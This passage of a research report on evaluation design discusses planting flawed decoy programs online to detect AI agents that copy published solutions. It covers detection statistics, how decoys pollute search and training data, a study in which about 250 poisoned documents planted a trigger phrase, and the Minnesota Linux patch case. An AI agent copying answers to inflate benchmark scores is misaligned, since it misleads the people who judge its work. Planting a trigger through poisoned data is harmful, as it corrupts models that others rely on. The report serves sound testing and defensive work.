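In the trial above, the error survives in 70% of copies and appears in 1% of work that wasn't copied, so a match on one task has a likelihood ratio of 70. The agent's searches return a decoy on 30% of tasks, and the agent opens it half the time, so it opens a decoy on 15% of tasks. The table shows how strongly a match on one task indicates copying on that task, depending on how often the agent copies a decoy it has opened.

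| Share of opened decoys that the agent adopts | Share of tasks on which it copies the decoy | Probability that a match is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9% | 87% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 52% |
| 1% | 0.15% | 10% |

For an agent that rarely copies, nine in ten single matches would be coincidences, because there are far more tasks on which the agent could make the error by itself. Each match is still exactly as strong as evidence of copying as it was before.

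Audits of real runs give only a rough estimate of how common copying is. On software-repair tasks, CAISI and Cursor found rates ranging from under 1% to more than half. Both audits covered real published fixes, which agents may find more easily than a new page by an unknown author, so an agent's overall copying rate is probably too high as a starting estimate of the chance that it copied a particular decoy.

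A tester with the full results also has to account for the other 39 tasks. Suppose one agent copies 9% of the time, as in the top row of the table, and another never copies. Counting chance matches, the probability of exactly one match in 40 tasks is about 15% for the copier and 27% for the agent that never copies. A single match is therefore slightly better evidence that the agent doesn't copy than that it does. But the copier is about 260 times as likely to produce exactly four matches, which is strong enough evidence to overcome considerable initial doubt that an agent is copying.

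## How decoys can pollute shared data, and how to limit it

Anyone can find and copy a decoy on the open web. A decoy causes pollution when it reaches people, search indexes, datasets or models other than the agent under test. This can mislead people who never agreed to take part in a test, and it can ruin the test because the tester no longer knows where the agent might have found the planted error.

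### How a decoy escapes

The flawed harbour program miscounts when a ship stays for 4,177 minutes or more. Suppose the tester posts it on a small website, and a student with a similar scheduling exercise finds it. The student tests it on a few short visits, gets the right answers and keeps it. The tester chose an error that ordinary checks would miss, so the student will probably miss it too.

An Inside Higher Ed columnist raises this objection to a professor who posted an exam with wrong answers online, a trap like the one Merriam set for his ethics students. The columnist would have minded less if the answers had stayed on the cheating site, but expected them to spread to social media and AI sites, where "a well-meaning student could mistake it for truth". The column gives no example of this happening.

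A coding agent that copies the program may also spread it by saving it in a public repository. Researchers can spread it by publishing full logs, which include the pages their agents read. Zhu and colleagues' results on authoritative-looking documents suggest that later agents may trust a copy in a well-kept repository more than the original.

Deleting the original doesn't delete the copies. Web archives keep old versions of pages, and when someone deletes a public repository on GitHub, the copies other users made there remain. Many AI developers also use large public crawls as training data. Once a crawl has collected the harbour page, the program stays in that snapshot, and a developer may train on it years later.

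A decoy can also become a source for other people's work, as happened with an invented disease called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the researcher Osmanovic Thunström tested whether AI systems would recognise the disease as fake by describing it in two reports on a preprint server, a site for papers that no journal has reviewed. Chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024, began to mention it as if it were real. Osmanovic Thunström said she had not expected preprints to carry so much weight. The server has since removed both reports.

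The case is good evidence that planted falsehoods can reach the public through AI products, but it doesn't show how they get there. Copilot can search the web, so it may have found the reports that way rather than through a model trained on them. If so, removing the reports would eventually stop the answers, but removal wouldn't correct a model that had already learned about the disease in training.

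### Why republication spoils the test

Once other sites carry the harbour program, the tester can't infer from a match which page the agent read. Blocking the original page helps only a little, because the agent can copy from a repost instead. Suppose the planted error appears in 12 of 100 runs with normal search and in 9 of 100 with the original page blocked. The agent may have copied from the original in all 12 and turned to a repost only when it couldn't find the original, so the tester can't conclude that the original accounts for only three of the 12 matches. To find out how many it accounts for, the tester needs the logs or has to find and block every repost.

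A match may also stop being evidence that the agent broke a rule. If the maintainer of a scheduling library adopts the decoy's flawed program, an agent can install that library during ordinary work and produce output that fails at exactly 4,177 minutes, even though it never looked up a solution.

The problem grows as developers release new models. A leaderboard that used the same 40 decoys every year would eventually test models trained on some of them. Running the models without search would reveal this, but the tester would then have to replace the affected tasks. It is best to create new decoys for each trial.

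### Whether decoys could change how a model behaves

A larger worry is that planted errors might damage a model beyond the task they were written for. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in their input.

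Ordinary decoys are very different from those documents, which all contained the same trigger phrase followed by hundreds of random tokens. The decoys in a trial have different errors and share no trigger, and 40 decoys are fewer than the 100 documents that failed to produce the effect. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with hidden flaws.

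The study does suggest that a few bad pages can cause harm even in a very large training set. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, and adding more clean data did not raise the number of documents needed. If hundreds of sites reposted the harbour program, a model might well learn to reproduce it when asked about berths. The fault would be narrow, but anyone who asked for such a program could receive that one.

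Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a planted behaviour, which was switching from English to German. The speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned documents into the training data, but they had too few cases to explain why. A tester therefore can't rely on later training to remove a decoy.

### Deliberately flawed patches for Linux

The best-documented case of researchers planting flawed code in a shared project comes from the University of Minnesota. In August 2020, researchers there used two invented names to send patches (proposed changes) to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They wanted to know whether a small fix that secretly added a bug would get past review.

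The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which includes several senior kernel developers, investigated the following spring. Lu (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, an email from one of the researchers, reproduces its report in full. Five patches had gone out under the invented names:

- One was an attempt at a genuine fix that the researchers said they had sent under a false name by accident.
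- Three contained bugs, and none of them entered the kernel.
- One was meant to contain a bug but was correct, because the researchers had misunderstood the code. A maintainer accepted it.

The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) describes all four of the study's patches as stopped at review, but the correct one was not. That patch also shows that code meant to be flawed can turn out to work, so a tester should run a decoy program and confirm that it fails as planned.

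The patches did most of their damage by reducing trust. In April 2021, after seven months of silence, the same research group sent some poor patches from another project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, suspected another experiment and asked the community to reject everything from the university. The university says the group sent these patches in good faith, but by then the developers had no easy way to tell honest mistakes from planted ones.

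Kernel developers reviewed 435 earlier changes by people connected with the group. They judged 349 correct and found 39 that still needed fixing. Most of the rest had already been fixed or no longer mattered. The three buggy patches had never entered the kernel, so the faults the review found were probably ordinary mistakes. Finding them was useful, but it took many people's work. A commenter on the Linux news site LWN counted 85 developers whom the board thanked for helping.

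The researchers withdrew their paper and apologised. Kees Cook (2021), a member of the board, thanked them for the apology and for working with the developers to sort things out.

A tester whose decoy was discovered could cause the same kind of trouble. If one program in a repository turns out to contain a planted error, users of the other programs have to wonder about those too. Decoys should therefore never share an account or repository with genuine work.

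### The case for and against deceiving third parties

Security researchers had objected to the Minnesota study before the dispute over the April patches. Sarah Jamie Lewis and others sent a letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, to the conference that had accepted the paper, objecting that it appeared to describe human-subjects experiments on open-source developers. The university's ethics board then decided that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference at first kept the paper.

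After a fuller investigation, the conference's programme committee changed its mind and concluded that the researchers had given the ethics board too little detail about the experiment (IEEE S&P, 2021). It criticised them for deceiving the developers, not debriefing them afterwards and risking new bugs in critical software. The committee judged the study against the Menlo Report, US guidelines for ethical research on computing that also cover people who are affected by an experiment without being its subjects, as readers of a decoy are.

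Commenters on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) disagreed about testing people without their consent. One thought comparisons with medical experiments were absurd and pointed out that companies routinely send their own staff fake phishing emails. Another replied that someone senior authorises those tests and that employees accept monitoring as a condition of their jobs. One of the researchers who had complained to the conference argued that wasting a person's time without consent is itself a harm. He allowed a narrow exception where asking for consent would defeat research of great public interest, provided an independent committee oversees it.

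Decoys have some claim to that exception. The tester can't ask every future reader for consent, and a public announcement could warn the agents. If copying inflates the scores that people use to judge AI systems, the public has an interest in detecting it. Posting a web page also requires no work from anyone else, unlike submitting a patch, which someone has to review. One kernel maintainer spent time teaching the supposed beginner how to correct a patch that the sender knew was bad.

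This difference between a page and a patch matters a great deal when choosing where to put a decoy. A flawed program on the tester's own website may mislead a reader. The same program submitted to a maintained library, an answer forum or a curated dataset also takes a volunteer's time and puts that volunteer's reputation behind it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines* now state that developers have consented to good-faith contributions but not to deliberately flawed patches or misleading information. They also allow researchers to study public code and messages freely, but require explicit agreement for experiments on developers.

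Honorlock's seeded exam sites raise a different problem, because they gave no answers and only recorded what visitors did. The Markup reports that Kurt Wilson, a student at the University of Central Florida, found about a dozen of them by looking for shared code and identical questions. Sarah Eaton, who studies academic integrity at the University of Calgary, called using such sites "entrapment". Honorlock did not respond to The Markup's questions, and it is unclear how many students the sites caught.

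The sites that tempted students also collected data from anyone else who visited. The Markup's reporters typed a phrase into one of them and saw the page record it. A decoy's server log has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it stores the network addresses of human readers along with those of agents. The tester can limit this by recording only what the test needs and deleting the rest on a fixed date. As Wilson's method of finding the sites shows, anyone who finds one decoy can find the others if they all use the same template.

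### What the hosts allow

GitHub's *Misinformation and Disinformation* policy bans false content that is likely to harm the public or to interfere with people's ability to take part in a free and open society. GitHub also considers whether the content has a clear disclaimer. A program that miscounts berths in an invented harbour probably falls outside the ban, but one that miscalculates drug doses could easily fall within it.

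A tester is more likely to break GitHub's rules about identity. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* prohibit fake accounts, automated starring and fraudulently misrepresenting one's identity or a site's purpose. Posting 40 decoys from 40 imaginary programmers would clearly break these rules, and so would using automated accounts to make a decoy look popular. A separate account in the tester's real name avoids both problems and keeps the decoys away from genuine work.

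Hugging Face puts more emphasis on consent. The company says in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that its content policy addresses consent to what users see. ConductAtlas, a site that records platforms' policies, quotes Hugging Face's description of consent as "a core value" in assessing content and its ban on spam, which includes "excessive bulk activity". These passages don't specifically address false solutions, so a tester should ask Hugging Face before uploading any. People download its datasets to train models, so an unlabelled flawed solution could pass directly into training data.

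Testers should not plant decoys in Wikipedia. It treats deliberate hoaxes as vandalism and can block people who add them. Many other sites and datasets also copy its articles, so a false statement there would be unusually hard to withdraw.

### Safeguards and their costs

Closed placement, in which only the tested agent can retrieve the decoy, prevents most pollution. IEEE S&P thought the Minnesota researchers would have learned as much or more, with far less risk, from an experiment on a simulated software project. Closed tests can answer some questions about decoys just as well, but they can't measure how often a commercial search product would find a solution on the live web.

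Even a closed decoy can leak if the tester publishes the logs or the agent posts its work online. The tester should block outgoing posts and remove the decoy's text before releasing any logs. If other researchers need the full text to check the results, a password-protected archive will keep it out of most crawls, even with the password printed beside it. The main drawback of removing the text is some inconvenience for those researchers.

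If a test has to use the open web, a correct decoy with a mark is safer than a flawed one. A student who copies the program that multiplies all times by 417 still gets the right number of berths. The signal is usually less durable, because rewriting the code removes a mark more easily than an error in its behaviour. But an agent that checks its work has no reason to remove a harmless mark, so the safer decoy may sometimes work better.

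Even correct decoys can pollute shared data. Publishing a solution to a task from a shared benchmark creates search-time contamination for everyone else who uses that benchmark. The tester should write new tasks for the trial and retire them afterwards, although this takes more work than borrowing existing ones.

A canary string helps AI developers keep the decoy out of training data. It should appear on the page and in a comment in the program file, since people often download the file alone. If a company runs separate crawlers for training data and search, the tester can also use the site's robots.txt file to refuse the training crawler and admit the search crawler. These measures don't weaken the test much, although an agent might recognise the canary as a sign of a benchmark. Both depend on developers' cooperation, and neither protects human readers.

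A sealed record lets other people identify the decoys later. Before publication, the tester lists each decoy's address, planted error and removal date, and gives the list to an independent person or committee. The tester also publishes a hash of the list, as *MedPhysBench* does for its test questions. When the trial ends, the tester releases the list and anyone can check it against the hash. This prevents the tester from inventing a planted error afterwards to fit an agent's mistake.

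The tester needs to add a long random number to the list before computing its hash. Otherwise, someone who knew the list's format and the 1,000 possible constants could hash every version and find the planted constant. The main drawback for the test is the risk of a leak. The record doesn't help readers during the trial, but it would protect the tester's other work from the kind of suspicion that the Minnesota group faced.

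A fixed end date limits how many people and crawlers see the decoy. Suppose a public crawl has a 10% chance of collecting the page each month. The chance that it collects the page at least once in $m$ months is

$$1 - 0.9^m$$

which is 19% after two months and 92% after two years. These figures are invented, but the risk rises in much the same way for any page that stays online. The cost is that all the runs must fit into the period, and a new page may spend several weeks of it waiting for search engines to list it. If it never ranks well, the tester has to accept an inconclusive trial.

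When the period ends, publishing a correction is better than leaving an empty page. The tester can replace the flawed program with a correct one at the same address and explain what was wrong, so that old links lead to the correction. This also gives readers the debriefing that the Minnesota developers never got from the researchers. The tester can find reposts by searching for the planted mark, the line that sets the constant to 4,177, and ask their owners to fix them.

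The correction, like any public description of the test, has to wait until after the last run, so earlier readers won't have it until then. If somebody reports during the trial that they relied on the program, the tester should publish the correction at once and give up the remaining runs.

### Labels that warn both readers and agents

A visible label directly above the code, such as "This program contains a deliberate error", would protect readers from the start. But the agent's tool will usually put the label in the agent's context along with the program, and the agent may then ignore the page or repair the error. The central conflict in using flawed decoys on the open web is that the information that protects readers can also stop the agent from behaving as it would with an ordinary published solution.

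In the earlier example of a trial with 40 decoys, each decoy had a 6.3% chance of producing a match, and the agent had about a 7% chance of producing none. If a label halved the rate at which the agent adopted solutions, the chance of no matches would rise to $0.9685^{40}$, or about 28%. A tester could easily mistake the label's effect for honest work.

Nobody appears to have measured whether a label changes how often agents copy solutions from the web. The nearest evidence comes from computer security and is mixed. Models in Horizon3.ai's questionnaire often took bait that they had recognised as a possible trap, while Tracebit found that a warning about decoys sharply reduced attackers' success. A tester could measure the label's effect in a closed environment by showing agents the same program in every run and including the label in only half of the runs.

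Testers might try to show the label only to people. Putting it in an image would hide it from tools that read only text, but also from blind people who use screen readers, and some agents could still read it in screenshots. Showing the label to human visitors but sending crawlers the program without it is called cloaking, and search engines may remove sites that do it. Neither method helps someone who finds the code on another site without the label.

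A vaguer notice may be a reasonable compromise for harmless tasks. It could say that the page belongs to a research project and that nobody should rely on the program without checking it. This would warn readers and give GitHub a disclaimer to consider, without telling the agent that the program contains a planted error. The notice might still make the agent more careful, so the tester should report its wording with the results and treat the measured copying rate as a probable underestimate.

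The conflict mostly disappears when a marked decoy is correct. Readers lose nothing by using a correct program, so a notice about the research project is enough and doesn't need to mention the mark. A vague notice is not enough for a decoy with an error that could hurt someone. The tester should label the error plainly or, if that would spoil the test, keep the decoy in a closed environment.
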